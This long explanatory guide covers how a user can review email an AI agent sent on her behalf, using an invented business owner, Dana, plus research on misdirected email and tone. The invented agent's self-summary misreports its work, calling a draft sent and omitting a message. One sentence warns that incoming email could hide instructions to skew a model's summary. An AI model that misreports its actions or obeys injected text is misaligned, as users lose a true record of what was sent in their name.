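The agent is also a poor choice to write the line, because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can carry over into the summary. If it thinks discounts are routine, it will probably describe this one as routine. If it has confused Dan Reed with Dan Reeve, it will report that it sent Dan the price list.

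Software should therefore copy every field in the line. Copying the recipient or the file name is easy, but quoting the message requires choosing a sentence. A simple program can find sentences that contain a percentage, an amount of money or a date. It would find the offer to Colin but miss "We'll cover the return shipping." A language model can look for promises like that, and the software can then confirm that the chosen sentence appears word for word in the message. If it doesn't, the line should show the start of the message instead.

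The quotation should include the whole sentence. "We can take 10% off" means something different if the sentence begins "If you order 500". When a message makes several promises, the line can quote the first and give the number of others. When a message is very short, the software should quote all of it. If all of message 15 is "See my last email. The date hasn't changed.", Dana could notice its tone from the quotation but not from the summary "Confirmed the delivery date".

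A model can safely do some of the other writing, such as naming a group of routine messages, briefly explaining what the customer had asked, or translating a message into Dana's language beside the original. When it summarizes what the agent sent, it should see only the agent's own text, without the incoming email that replies often include. That email could contain hidden instructions telling the model to describe the reply as a thank-you note.

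The software should take each message's status from the provider, not from a model. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* relays a Reuters report that some Meta employees who tested Muse before its release found that it sometimes silently ignored errors. If the same agent wrote the digest, it might leave out a failed send.

### Order by time, person or risk

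A chronological digest is the easiest to compare with the provider's log. It also shows what information the agent had at each point in the day. But it would put the discount 19th in a list of 24, and Dana might have stopped reading carefully by then.

Grouping the messages by person brings together everything the agent told one customer, even if some of it went by email and some through a marketplace chat. Dana could see whether the agent had given a customer two different delivery dates. She would still have to read the whole list to find the most urgent message, and the software might treat one customer with two addresses as two people.

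Ordering by risk puts the serious messages first, provided that the software recognizes them. Dana doesn't need a precise score for this. The software could use four levels:

1. Promises about money or dates, and confidential information sent outside the company.
2. Messages the software couldn't check, and failed or missing sends.
3. Messages whose tone might damage a relationship.
4. Everything else.

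Within a level, the message with the nearest deadline should come first. Messages 7 and 19 are both in the first level, and message 19 goes first because Dana has only until Friday to deliver Colin's order or tell him she can't. Someone more worried about the leaked prices could reasonably put message 7 first.

Dana may also want to move a message up because of who received it. She can give the software a list of her most important clients, so a flagged reply to Joan Pruitt, the long-standing client in message 15, goes near the top.

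For most users, the best arrangement lists the riskiest messages first and groups the rest by conversation, with a button to sort everything by time. With any ranking by risk, the software may fail to recognize that a message is harmful and put it at the bottom. This is a bigger problem if the digest leaves out the bottom of the list.

### Everything or only the exceptions

A digest of exceptions shows only the messages that the software flagged. It would be very short on most days, which would appeal to someone who uses an agent to save time. But Dana can't use it to catch a mistake the software missed.

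Siegler expects "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse. He means incoming email, where a person who gets no answer may write again. If an agent doesn't flag a mistake in a message it sent, the recipient may not point it out either, especially if they benefit from it.

A rough calculation with invented rates shows what the full list adds. Suppose the agent makes three mistakes a day, or 60 in a month of 20 working days. The software flags 80% of them and never flags a good message. Dana recognizes 90% of the flagged mistakes, and 30% of the unflagged ones when she sees only one line for each.

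| | Only the exceptions | Every message |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged mistakes Dana catches | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Unflagged mistakes she catches | 0 | 3.6 |
| Unflagged lines she reads | 0 | 432 |

Reading the 432 unflagged lines at five seconds each would take her 36 minutes a month, or ten minutes for each extra mistake she caught. That is a good use of time if one of those mistakes is a discount on a large order, but not if they are all slightly abrupt replies.

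The larger problem is that Dana can't find out how much the software misses if she sees only the messages it flags. A month without flags could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the software recognized none. She can check by reading in full three unflagged messages a day, which the software picks at random. In the example, 12 of the 432 unflagged messages, or about 2.8%, contain a mistake. If she recognized every mistake she read, her chance of finding at least one in the 60 messages she read that month would be about 1 − 0.972⁶⁰, or 82%. The reading would take 90 seconds a day.

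The digest should therefore include every message, with the routine ones in groups that Dana can open. If she is too busy to open them, the three random messages give her a small check on the rest. If an agent sent hundreds of messages a day, the full list would be impractical and the random sample would matter more.

### An immediate notice or a daily digest

If Dana's agent sends messages at random times during an eight-hour day and she gets a digest at the end, she sees a message four hours after it was sent, on average, but the recipient can read it within minutes. Engadget warns that the recipient will probably find a mistake before the user does, and that warning applies to any digest that arrives hours after the message.

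An immediate notice lets her respond sooner. If she learned of the discount a minute after the agent offered it, she could write to Colin before he told his own customer to expect the parts on Friday. But if the software sent a notice for each of the 24 messages, she would get one every 20 minutes and would soon ignore them.

The software should send immediate notices only for messages at the first level of risk, which would have meant two notices that day. The rest can wait for the digest. A curt reply, for example, offends the client as soon as they read it, and Dana can apologize just as well at four o'clock as at noon.

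The best time to send the digest is probably an hour before the user stops work. She then has time to call a customer, and the office she needs to reach is more likely to be open. Messages the agent sends in the evening go into the next day's digest, but serious ones still trigger a notice.

The digest should arrive even on days when the agent sends nothing. Otherwise, if the software broke, Dana might take the missing digest to mean that the agent had been idle.

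### What current products show after a send

Meta (2026) comes closest to promising a full record. In its announcement of Muse, it lists sending an email among the sensitive actions that need approval, and it promises users "a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do." The announcement doesn't describe the entries, so a buyer can't tell whether they include the recipient's address and the text or contain only "Sent email".

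According to OpenAI, a user can tap a dot's profile in ChatGPT to see its work in progress, what it is watching in the background, and its recent results. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reports that each activity appears as in progress, scheduled or completed. These labels describe the state of a task, so a user would have to open a completed task such as "follow up with customers" to find out whether it produced one email or ten.

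Users can also check their conversation with the dot, where scheduled runs and unprompted updates both appear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Resetting the dot deletes its conversations, so a user who resets a misbehaving dot should save the conversation first, or they may lose the best account of what it did.

One of OpenAI's examples, a dot that tracks what a salesperson has promised each prospect, is close to a digest of commitments. That list would be useful to Dana only if it showed who had made each promise. If the dot offered Colin 10% off by mistake and then added the offer to her list, she might assume she had made it herself. OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address. Copies of emails sent from that address may not be in the user's mailbox, and the digest would have to cover them too.

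Organizations can see more than individual users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), ChatGPT Enterprise members can lock a chat to hide it from their history, but it stays in the conversation logs available through OpenAI's compliance system. An administrator could look in those logs for a message that the user can no longer find in search.

Since July 7, Claude has been able to send email through Microsoft 365 if an organization's administrators allow it, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic added a monthly recap that shows users the topics they spent time on and their busiest hour with Claude. None of the 2026 entries announces a list of the emails Claude has sent. With the Gmail connector, a user can easily check a single email by returning to the conversation where Claude sent it, but reviewing a month of email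 this way is hard.

Anthropic's workplace agent, Claude Tag, has an Activity page with tabs for scheduled work, memory and network events. Anthropic says there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked." It warns that requests can be missing from the network export and tells administrators to check the connected service's own audit log. Organizations on the Enterprise plan can read full transcripts, including tool calls, through an API. A developer could build a digest from these transcripts, but an organization without a developer would have trouble doing so.

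An organization that uses Microsoft's Copilot Cowork to send email can build a list of the sent messages from Exchange's message trace, but it would have to get their text elsewhere.

Dana could also make a simple digest herself. She could give a second assistant permission to read her mail but not send it, and have it quote one sentence from each email in her Sent folder every afternoon. This digest would be independent of the agent that sent the emails, but it would still miss message 11 and couldn't show which messages she had approved.

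### Dana's digest, done badly and done well

In this invented example, the agent writes its own summary of Wednesday, October 14:

```
I sent 24 messages today. I answered questions about stock and
deliveries, sent Dan the price list, confirmed Joan's delivery
date and replied to a client about pricing. You're all caught up!
```

Dana would probably read this digest in ten seconds and go home. It mentions all three mistakes but doesn't give her enough detail to recognize them. She could take "Dan" to be her colleague, and "about pricing" is too general to reveal the discount. The total is right only by accident, because the agent counted the draft and left out message 11.

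Here is a better digest of the same day:

The agent sent 24 emails for Dana between 4 p.m. Tuesday and 4 p.m. Wednesday. Six were approved, and 18 were sent under a standing permission. One reply is still a draft.

| No. | Recipient | In the message's own words | Attached | Permission | Can you stop it? | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Colin Ashby, Ashby Pumps (known) | "We can take 10% off this order and have it with you by Friday." | None | Standing | No, delivered | Discount and delivery date |
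| 7 | Dan Reed, Halden Motors (known) | "Here's the new internal price list." | internal-prices.xlsx | Standing | No, delivered | Internal file sent to a customer |
| 15 | Joan Pruitt, Pruitt Boatyard (known, important client) | "See my last email. The date hasn't changed." | None | Standing | No, delivered | Possibly curt |
| 11 | Greg Tallis, Tallis Freight (new) | No text available | Unknown | Standing | No, sent | Not checked; missing from the agent's report |
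| Draft | Ellen Marsh, Marsh Roofing (known) | "Your order left this morning." | None | Not sent | Yes, in Drafts | The agent reported it as sent |

| Other messages | Numbers | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reply to Colin Ashby about stock | 14 | Standing |
| Answers about stock | 1, 3, 8, 20 | Standing |
| Order and shipping confirmations | 4, 6, 10, 16, 21, 24 | Standing |
| Meeting times | 12, 18, 23 | Standing |
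| Messages you approved | 2, 5, 9, 13, 17, 22 | Approved |

On screen, message 14 would appear under message 19, and each number would link to its message. Dana can start with Colin, whose order she has two days to deliver. Then she can ask Dan Reed to delete the price list, call Joan, and find out what the agent wrote to Greg Tallis. Before she sends the draft, she should also check that Ellen's order actually left.

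This version assumes that the software flagged all three mistakes. It is most likely to miss the curt reply, message 15, which contains no amount, date or attachment. It could then group the message with the order and shipping confirmations, where Dana would see the text only if she opened the group. She can prevent this by having the software list every message to her most important clients on its own line.

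## Spotting a wrong recipient

In the better of Dana's two invented digests, message 7 came second because the software recognized an internal file going to a customer. If the file had been called prices.xlsx, the software might not have flagged it, and the line would have shown a supplier sending a price list to a known customer. To catch the mistake, Dana would have had to remember that she wanted the list to go to Dan Reeve, not Dan Reed.

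### How messages reach the wrong person

People and agents both send messages to the wrong person, but they usually go wrong at different points:

| Error | How a person makes it | How an agent makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar name | Accepts the wrong suggestion when the mail program completes a name | Searches for "Dan", finds two and picks one |
| Reply-all | Clicks the wrong button, or replies to everyone from habit | Copies every address from the earlier message |
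| Stale thread | Reuses an old conversation without checking who is in it | Replies in whichever conversation its search found |
| Confused channel | Types in the wrong chat window | Matches a chat's name to the wrong chat |
| Right person, wrong content | Attaches the wrong file | Retrieves the wrong file, or adds details from another conversation |

Most of the human errors are slips, in which someone means to do one thing and does another. The MIT course notes *User Interface Design & Implementation* describe one kind, the capture error, in which a familiar sequence of actions replaces another that starts the same way. Someone who answers most project emails with reply-all can easily do the same with a private complaint about the project.

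Carvalho and Cohen (2007), in *Preventing Information Leaks in Email*, blame many of these slips on mail programs that complete partly typed addresses too readily. They mention the linguist Steven Abney, who received a lot of other people's email while he worked at AT&T because he was alphabetically the first Steven in the company directory.

An agent's mistakes are more likely to come from turning the user's words into an address than from typing habits. Suppose Dana writes "send Dan the new price list". The agent searches her contacts and past email for "Dan", finds two matches and has to choose. It might pick the Dan who wrote most recently or the one whose emails mention prices, and either rule could lead it to Dan Reed. If it finds no match, it might guess an address from the pattern of other addresses at the company.

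Agents can also mistake two people for one. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint describes how Shalini Dinesh, a parent in Austin, had Meta's agent Muse organize her son's 13th birthday party. Two invited children had the same first name, and Muse combined them into one entry on the guest list. Dinesh caught the mistake when she checked the list.

An agent that has confused two people is unlikely to notice the mistake when it rereads its own email, so the assistant's software should check the contact lookup. If the name in Dana's request matches more than one contact, the software can ask her whether she means Dan Reeve in finance or Dan Reed at Halden Motors. It would need to interrupt her only when a name is ambiguous.

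### The bank balances Grok Bot posted in Slack

Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, had used Grok Bot since August without trouble. He had set up two agents to keep his personal and work affairs separate. He gave one, "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts, and linked the other, "Chief of Staff", to his work Slack.

Then one of his employees sent him a "heads up" with a screenshot of a message in the team's Slack. According to Mint, the message showed his checking and savings balances, the construction costs of a house project, and recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance. When Mac demanded to know how Personal CFO had ended up posting there, it replied, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period."

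The agent had confused chat groups with similar names. Mac wrote in a later post that the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", and said the Grok Bot team had told him they had fixed the problem. Users would want to know whether Grok Bot now asks when two chats have similar names or has only become better at guessing, but Mint doesn't report what the team changed.

Read-only access kept the agent from moving Mac's money, but it didn't limit where the agent could repeat what it had read. Neither did giving the agents separate names and jobs. A safer setup would prevent an agent that reads bank accounts from posting in a company's Slack, so that if it confused a name, it would get an error message instead of disclosing the information. If one agent needs both kinds of access, its software should identify each chat by its permanent ID and, before the first post, show the user the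 workspace, the channel and how many people can read it.

People mix up personal and work accounts even when no agent is involved. *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*, from Guernsey's data protection regulator, the ODPA, attributes several breaches in that quarter to people who used personal email accounts for work. An agent connected to both a user's personal and work accounts could make the same mistake.

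### How common misdirected email is

Misdirected email was the most common kind of data breach that organizations reported to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in 2023. The company Beyond Encryption, citing ICO figures on its blog, lists 1,744 incidents of data emailed to the wrong recipient (16% of the total), 1,267 of unauthorized access and 1,230 of ransomware.

Organizations in Guernsey reported 65 breaches in the first quarter of 2026, and misdirected email was again the most common type, according to ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* (2026).

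These figures cover only incidents that involved personal data and that an organization noticed and reported. They would leave out message 7 if the price list named no individuals. They also don't include the number of emails people sent correctly, so they can't be used to calculate how often an email goes to the wrong recipient.

Surveys suggest that most mistakes never reach a regulator. The Irish Times' *The awful agony of the misdirected email* (2023) cites a poll in which about 40% of workers in the US and the UK had recently emailed the wrong person. In the same poll, 20% claimed to have lost their job as a result, which seems high enough to cast some doubt on the 40% figure.

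Organizations don't always find the mistake themselves. MediaPost's *Sending Sensitive Information To The Wrong People Results In Data Loss* reports a survey in which 41% of companies said they often learned of a misdirected email from the recipient. The survey was by Abnormal AI, which sells email security and so has an interest in the problem. In Guernsey, by contrast, organizations most often learned of breaches from their own employees. An employee who addressed an email may realize the mistake a minute later. If an agent addressed it, nobody remembers doing so, and more of these reports may come from recipients, as Mac's did.

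### Looking for the recipient who doesn't fit

Software can look for a wrong recipient by comparing an email with the sender's past correspondence. Carvalho and Cohen called their 2007 paper the first attempt to solve the problem. They treated the wrong recipient as an outlier, the person on the address line whose usual email is least like the one being sent.

They used the Enron archive, a collection of real email that a US regulator made public while investigating fraud at the energy company. Their version held 252,759 messages from 151 employees, and they tested the method on 20 of them. They trained the software on the oldest 90% of each person's sent email, along with email that person had received, and tested it on the newest 10% of the sent email.

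Known cases of misdirected email are rare, so Carvalho and Cohen simulated them. For each message, a program picked one of the real recipients and searched the sender's address book for another address that began with the same three letters. If it found none, it tried two letters, then one, then any address in the book. It then added the address it found to the message as the wrong recipient.

The software then worked in five steps:

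1. It turned each email into a list of word weights. A word got a high weight if it was frequent in that email but rare in others.
2. It found the 30 past emails most similar to the new one.
3. It scored each recipient by adding up the similarity of those among the 30 that had involved that person.
4. It combined this score with facts about the sender's contacts, such as how often the two people wrote to each other.
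5. It ranked the recipients and picked the one who fitted worst.

It measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of weights, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Two emails with no words in common score 0, and two that use the same words in the same proportions score 1.

The results depended heavily on what the software knew about the sender's contacts:

| Information used | Messages in which it picked the wrong recipient correctly |
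|---|---|
| None (a random choice) | 40.6% |
| Text only | 56.1% |
| Text, and contacts with similar addresses | 71.8% |
| Text, and which recipients usually appear together | 74.8% |
| Text, and how often the two people correspond | 80.4% |
| All of these | 81.4% |

Adding data on how often people corresponded helped the software most, so it had apparently learned to flag recipients the sender seldom wrote to. That would catch a half-forgotten contact whom the mail program suggested by accident. It would help less with Dan Reed, a customer who may exchange more email with Dana than her own colleague does.

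The comparison with similar addresses suits message 7 better, although it added the least in this test. For each recipient, the software checked whether the email better fitted another contact whose address started the same way. If Dana's past emails about internal prices had all gone to Dan Reeve, the software could prompt her to check whether she meant him.

The 81.4% also comes from an easier task than a mail program faces. Every test message contained exactly one wrong recipient, and the software only had to pick it out. Carvalho and Cohen didn't test it on messages without a mistake, so they report no false alarm rate. When an email has only one recipient, as message 7 does, that person is always the worst fit. The software would need a cutoff for how badly someone must fit before it warns the user.

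The researchers also looked for real mistakes by searching the archive for follow-up emails that contained "sorry", "accident" or "mistake". They found two they could use, one with 20 recipients and the other with 44. The software failed on both in all 100 attempts. Each email had gone to an address the sender had never dealt with before, but the practice mistakes had included only people from the address book.

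Carvalho and Cohen then added some unfamiliar addresses to the practice mistakes. The software now found the wrong recipient about 90% of the time in the first email and 25% of the time in the second. The second email had four unfamiliar addresses, so picking one of them at random would do as well. Because they changed the method after seeing it fail on these two emails, these results aren't an independent test of the change. The change also lowered the score on the simulated mistakes from 81.4% to 76.0%.

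### Checking for a shared topic

A program that evaluates recipients by their past email with the sender will flag anyone the sender has never written to. Zilberman, Shabtai and Rokach tried to solve this in *Analyzing Group Communication for Preventing Data Leakage via Email* (2010) by looking at email across the whole organization.

One program sorts past emails into topics and records who has sent or received email about each one. When someone writes a new email, the program looks up the topics that the sender and the recipient have in common. It flags the recipient if they share none, or if the email isn't similar enough to the closest shared topic. Two engineers on the same project can therefore email each other about it for the first time without a warning.

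The early results were poor. Zilberman and colleagues used 22,081 Enron emails and added randomly chosen wrong recipients to the test messages. They suggested judging known contacts by past correspondence and unknown ones by topic. This would have caught 95% of the wrong recipients the sender knew and 51% of those the sender didn't know, but it would also have flagged about 40% of the correct recipients in both groups.

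Three years later, Zilberman and colleagues reported much better rates in *Analyzing group E-mail exchange to detect data leakage* (2013). The topic method, again tested on Enron's email, caught 87% of the wrong recipients and flagged only 0.5% of the correct ones.

Even a good topic check can miss a wrong recipient if the user often discusses the same topic with that person. Dana regularly discusses prices with Dan Reed, so an email to him about prices would look normal, even though this one contained prices he should never see.

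### How many flags would be right

The number of false flags depends on how many emails are correct, and nearly all of them are. If *p* is the share of messages with a wrong recipient, *d* the share of those the software catches, and *f* the share of correct messages it flags, then:

share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose Dana's agent sends 200 messages, each to one person, and gets two of the recipients wrong. At the 2013 rates, the software would flag about 1.7 of the two misaddressed messages (0.87 × 2) and about 1.0 of the 198 correct ones (0.005 × 198). If the agent sends 24 messages a day, Dana would see fewer than three flags in about eight working days, and nearly two-thirds of them would be right.

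Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumptions, for 200 messages | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 rates, 1 message in 100 wrong | 1.7 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 2013 rates, 1 message in 1,000 wrong | 0.2 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 5% of correct messages flagged, 1 in 100 wrong | 1.7 | 9.9 | 15% |
| 2010 rates for known contacts, 1 in 100 wrong | 1.9 | 79 | 2% |

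The software catches more mistakes in the last row than in the first, but Dana would have to check about 80 flags to find them and would probably turn it off.

The same arithmetic makes accuracy a poor guide when choosing a product. Zilberman and colleagues mention another method that reached nearly 92% accuracy on real email by examining details such as the greeting, the time and the size of attachments. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on Dana's 200 messages.

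Software may also do worse in Dana's mailbox than it did on the Enron archive. The 2010 test used random wrong recipients, who often had little to do with the email, whereas an agent picks a recipient for a reason. If it chose Dan Reed because his past emails mention prices, it relied on the same evidence as the software checking it, so the software will tend not to flag him.

The software also has less to learn from in Dana's small-business mailbox than it would in a large company's years of email between colleagues. Dana can't see what her customers write to one another, and many of her own messages are short, such as "Here's the new internal price list." The software should learn only from emails Dana wrote or approved, which limits it further.

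Zilberman and colleagues describe a later study in which Carvalho tested the idea with real users, through an add-on for Mozilla's Thunderbird. Participants used it for their daily email, and it suggested recipients to remove and recipients they had forgotten. More than 15% said it had prevented a real mistake, and more than 80% said they would keep using it if it had a few improvements. This is better evidence of usefulness than a simulation, but participants couldn't report mistakes that neither they nor the add-on noticed.

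### What newer methods add

Later research tested whether such software works at a company other than the one it was trained on. *Entities of Interest* (2021) describes a model that predicts who should receive an email from its content and from who writes to whom in the organization. The model was trained on Enron's email and tested on a separate archive called Avocado. Both kinds of information improved the predictions. An assistant could use a model like this to rank the likely recipients of a finished email and warn the user if the actual one ranks low.

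*Detecting and preventing misdirected emails with correspondence semantics*, from the security company Darktrace, describes software that compares the meaning of an email with earlier messages between the same people. This should help when two emails discuss the same thing in different words. The software looks for unusual messages and doesn't need confirmed mistakes to learn from, because misdirected emails are, in Darktrace's words, "both uncommon and embarrassing". It can also suggest a similar address that fits the email better. Darktrace gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so a buyer should ask for both.

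### Helping people see who will get the message

Dana can also catch a wrong recipient herself if the screen shows each person's full name and company, as the better digest did. The software should take the company from her contacts or from the part of the address after the @ sign, not from the agent.

People may not notice a problem with an address even when they are shown it. *Presenting Suspicious Details in User-Facing E-mail Headers Does Not Improve Phishing Detection* tested whether people spot fraudulent email more easily when they see only the header, without a convincing message to distract them. Fewer than 30% of the participants detected most of the phishing emails whichever part they saw, and they did worst with the header alone. Dana's task is easier in that she knows her contacts and nobody is trying to fool her, but the result is still a reason not to rely on the address line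 alone.

Marking a message "First message to this person" would help users catch an address the agent guessed. An "External" mark shows an employee that an email is leaving the company, which is useful if most of their email stays inside. Dana writes mainly to customers, so almost every line in her digest would carry the mark, and she would stop noticing it. The mark would help her more if it appeared only on external messages with an internal file attached.

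In October 2009, Gmail introduced a warning called "Got the wrong Bob?" for group emails. In an example from eWeek's *Google Gmail's 'Got the Wrong Bob' Seeks to Curb E-Mail Embarrassment*, someone who usually writes to Tim, Angela and Bob Smith adds Bob Jones instead, and Gmail prompts them to check whether they meant Bob Smith. Naming the likely alternative lets the user answer at once. But Zilberman and colleagues point out that the warning couldn't help with an email to a single person, because it relied on which people a user usually emails together.

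A mail program can also show photographs of the recipients. Lieberman (2006), in *Facemail*, a master's thesis at MIT, designed an addition to a mail program that displays their faces while the user writes. He wanted users to be able to catch a mistyped address, an accidental reply-all or the wrong address altogether at a glance. The program had to find a photo for each address and, for a mailing list, work out who was on it. An accidental reply-all would be hard to miss because the user would see a crowd of faces when expecting only one.

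Faces would help Dana only with people she knows by sight. She would probably recognize her colleague Dan Reeve, but she may have dealt with some customers for years without meeting them. A company logo could replace a missing photo. Lieberman's design also supports someone who is still writing an email and can change the address. The messages in a digest have already been sent, so a face can only help Dana find the mistake sooner.

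### Which checks would catch message 7

Each of these methods would have treated Dana's email to Dan Reed differently:

| Check | Result for message 7 |
|---|---|
| "First message to this person" | No warning, because he is an existing customer |
| "External" mark | A warning, but the same one as on most of her email |
| Gmail's 2009 warning | No warning, because the email has one recipient |
| Shared topic | Probably no warning, because she discusses prices with him |
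| Two contacts who match "Dan" | A question before the agent sends the email |
| Internal file going outside the company | A warning |

The last two checks work best here, and neither needs a statistical model. A program can compare names in a contact list, or compare a file's label with the recipient's company, in a fraction of a second. Carvalho and Cohen suggested that software could reduce false alarms by accounting for how serious a mistake would be, for instance by treating email that leaves the company as riskier.

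The file check depends on someone labeling the file. Dana could keep confidential documents in one folder and have the software treat everything in it as internal, whatever the agent calls the attachment. The software should also recognize copies, because an agent might paste the prices into the body of the email. Statistical detection is more useful for mistakes that no simple rule describes, such as sending one customer a message about another's late payment.

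### What to do about a misdirected message

Dana should first limit who can read the message. If the software is still holding it, she should cancel it. Once it has gone to another company, recall won't work. If the email links to an online file, she can remove the recipient's access, which may stop him from opening the file even though he has the email. She can't remove his access to an attachment that has already been sent.

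She should then tell the wrong recipient quickly. The Irish Times recommends confessing immediately and apologizing. Dana could phone Dan Reed, then follow up in writing so that she has a record:

```
Subject: File I sent you by mistake

Dan,

You received a spreadsheet from me this morning that I meant for a colleague. Please delete it without forwarding it, and reply once you have. I'm sorry for the mix-up.

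Dana
```

This email doesn't repeat what was in the file or attach it again. Dana should write it herself and enter the address by hand, because the agent that confused the two men might send the apology to Dan Reeve. Even if Reed confirms that he has deleted the file, she can't be sure he didn't read it, so she should assume he may know her prices the next time they negotiate.

Dan Reeve still needs the price list, which is easy to forget while dealing with the mistake. Dana should send it to him and check the agent's other messages to both men for earlier mix-ups.

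If the file contains personal data, the law may require a report. A list of product prices normally contains none, but a list that names individual buyers who get special terms does. In the UK, an organization must report a personal data breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the organization must also tell them. According to ODPA, Guernsey requires a report of any personal data breach within the same 72 hours. Other places have different rules and deadlines.

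The 72 hours include weekends. If Dana first learned of the mistake from her digest at 4 p.m. on Wednesday, October 14, she would have until 4 p.m. on Saturday. She should find out whether she has to report without waiting for Reed's answer. Her notes should include when the agent sent the message, when she discovered the mistake, what the file contained, who received it and what she did next.

A reported breach rarely leads to a fine. The ICO issued eight penalty notices for breaches of UK data protection law in 2025/26, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*. The ICO's 2023 figures imply about 10,900 reported incidents in a year. But the harm to the people named in a message can be serious. The law firm Slaughter and May argues in *You've been warned* that accidental breaches often hurt individuals more than cyberattacks do. One of its examples is the UK Ministry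 of Defence's accidental release of personal data about people in a program to relocate Afghans.

Finally, Dana should correct whatever led the agent to the wrong man. She can add each person's company to her contacts and tell the agent that "Dan" in a message about internal business means Dan Reeve. The agent might lose or misread that instruction, so she should also require it to get her approval before sending any internal file outside the company.

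## Spotting a wrong tone

Joan Pruitt, a long-standing client, had asked about a delivery date, and the agent replied in message 15, "See my last email. The date hasn't changed." The reply was accurate and went to the right person, but Joan might wonder what she had done to annoy Dana. A colleague in the warehouse might not mind the same reply.

A tone is wrong when it doesn't fit the relationship between two people or the occasion for the message. *Your spouse needs professional help* (Jurgens, Seth and colleagues, 2023) had annotators judge whether a message would offend the listener or make them uncomfortable in 49 kinds of relationship. The annotators accepted "You need to get out more" from a friend but not from a complete stranger. Very direct messages such as "you made a mistake there" often seemed inappropriate when the listener had higher status. The paper estimates that about 19%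 of the appropriate messages in a large set of conversations could seem inappropriate in another relationship.

When Dana reviews a message, she can break its tone down into features that she can see:

| Feature | A mismatch in a message to Joan |
|---|---|
| Greeting | "Dear Ms. Pruitt" after years of "Hi Joan" |
| Formality | "Kindly be advised that your order has shipped" |
| Directness | "See my last email" when she is worried about a date |
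| Apology | None for a late order, or three for a delay of an hour |
| Warmth | "Thrilled to help!" in answer to a complaint |
| Length | Five paragraphs to confirm a date |
| Humor | A joke about sinking in the week she lost a boat |

An apology can also concede fault, which makes it a possible commitment as well as a question of tone.

### Why tone is hard to judge in an email

People overestimate how well their tone comes across in writing. In *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), students conveyed serious and sarcastic statements to a partner by email or by voice. The email writers expected their partners to identify the tone about 78% of the time, but the partners managed about 56%, where guessing would have given 50%. Partners who heard the statements got about three-quarters right, close to what the speakers had expected.

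The researchers attribute this overconfidence to egocentrism. A writer "hears" the sentence in the tone they intend and has trouble imagining it any other way. Knowing the reader well may make the problem worse. *The Closeness-Communication Bias* (Carter, Epley and colleagues, 2011) found that people who used ambiguous phrases to convey a meaning overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger.

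Dana didn't write message 15, so she has no intended tone in mind and may notice a curtness that she would miss in her own email. But she knows that the parts are on schedule and that nobody is annoyed with Joan, and Joan doesn't. Dana may also be lenient with her own agent. Euronews (2025) reported on a study in which professionals judged AI assistance more leniently in their own emails than in a supervisor's.

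None of these experiments tested someone reviewing a message that software had already sent in their name, so it is unclear whether Dana would judge tone better or worse than a writer does. She can read Joan's question first, then read the reply twice, once in a friendly voice and once in an irritated one. If the irritated reading sounds just as natural, Joan may have taken it that way.

### How recipients react to a model's style

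Readers generally like AI-written messages when they aren't told that AI wrote them. *Should you use AI to write work emails?* (Alsup, 2024) describes research in which almost 900 professionals read a correction, a congratulation and an apology generated by AI tools. Those who didn't know about the AI saw all three as positive. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025), people choosing between human and AI feedback on someone's performance, such as a presentation, preferred the AI's in 66% of trials. Disclosing the use of AI lowers these ratings, but most agents' emails carry no label.

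An unlabeled message also reflects on the person whose name is on it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants who were told nothing about AI formed almost the same impression of a sender as participants who knew a person had written the message. If Joan finds message 15 rude, she will probably think Dana was rude.

These studies mostly asked people to judge single messages in invented situations. A real client can compare a message with years of earlier email and notice that it doesn't sound like Dana, even if it is polite.

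Models tend to write in one polite style. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) rated emails for formality and empathy. The models' emails clustered at the high end of both, while people's varied much more. When a model rewrote a person's email, the email moved toward the same cluster. *PersonaMail* (2026) warns that a polite, generic draft can erase the casualness, humor and cultural references that the writer would have used.

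Zhao and Hawkins found that models hedged and softened their praise even when the performance was excellent, whereas people usually build rapport through compliments and signs of interest. A reader could take hedged praise as a sign of disappointment. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but newer work still finds gaps in how models handle politeness. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, frontier models were too direct in situations that call for taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, and fell more than 40% short of native speakers.

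Message 15 is therefore an unusual mistake for a model, which would more often send Joan a long, slightly stiff reply. Dana might have caused it by telling the agent to keep its answers short, or the agent might have learned to write briefly from her notes to colleagues. If she finds such an instruction, she should limit it to the people it suits.

### Whether an agent can sound like its user

Giving a model samples of someone's writing helps, but only up to a point. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models a summary of a real email from the Enron archive and five other emails by the same person, then asked for a new version in that person's style. A program trained on the writing of 150 Enron employees tried to identify the author:

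| Who wrote the email | True author among the program's top five guesses |
|---|---|
| The person | 80% |
| A model with five samples | 56% to 62% |
| A model with no samples | 27% to 29% |

Adding more samples, up to ten, made little difference. In a follow-up test, choosing samples on the same topic as the new email cut the program's success from 69% to 36%. An agent that looks up Dana's old emails about delivery dates before writing a new one may therefore copy her style less well than an agent that picks her old emails at random.

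Another program in the study checked whether two emails had the same author. It accepted about 96% of the imitations, but also about 85% of the emails written by models given no samples. A vendor's claim that its drafts pass an authorship check is therefore weak evidence that they sound like the user.

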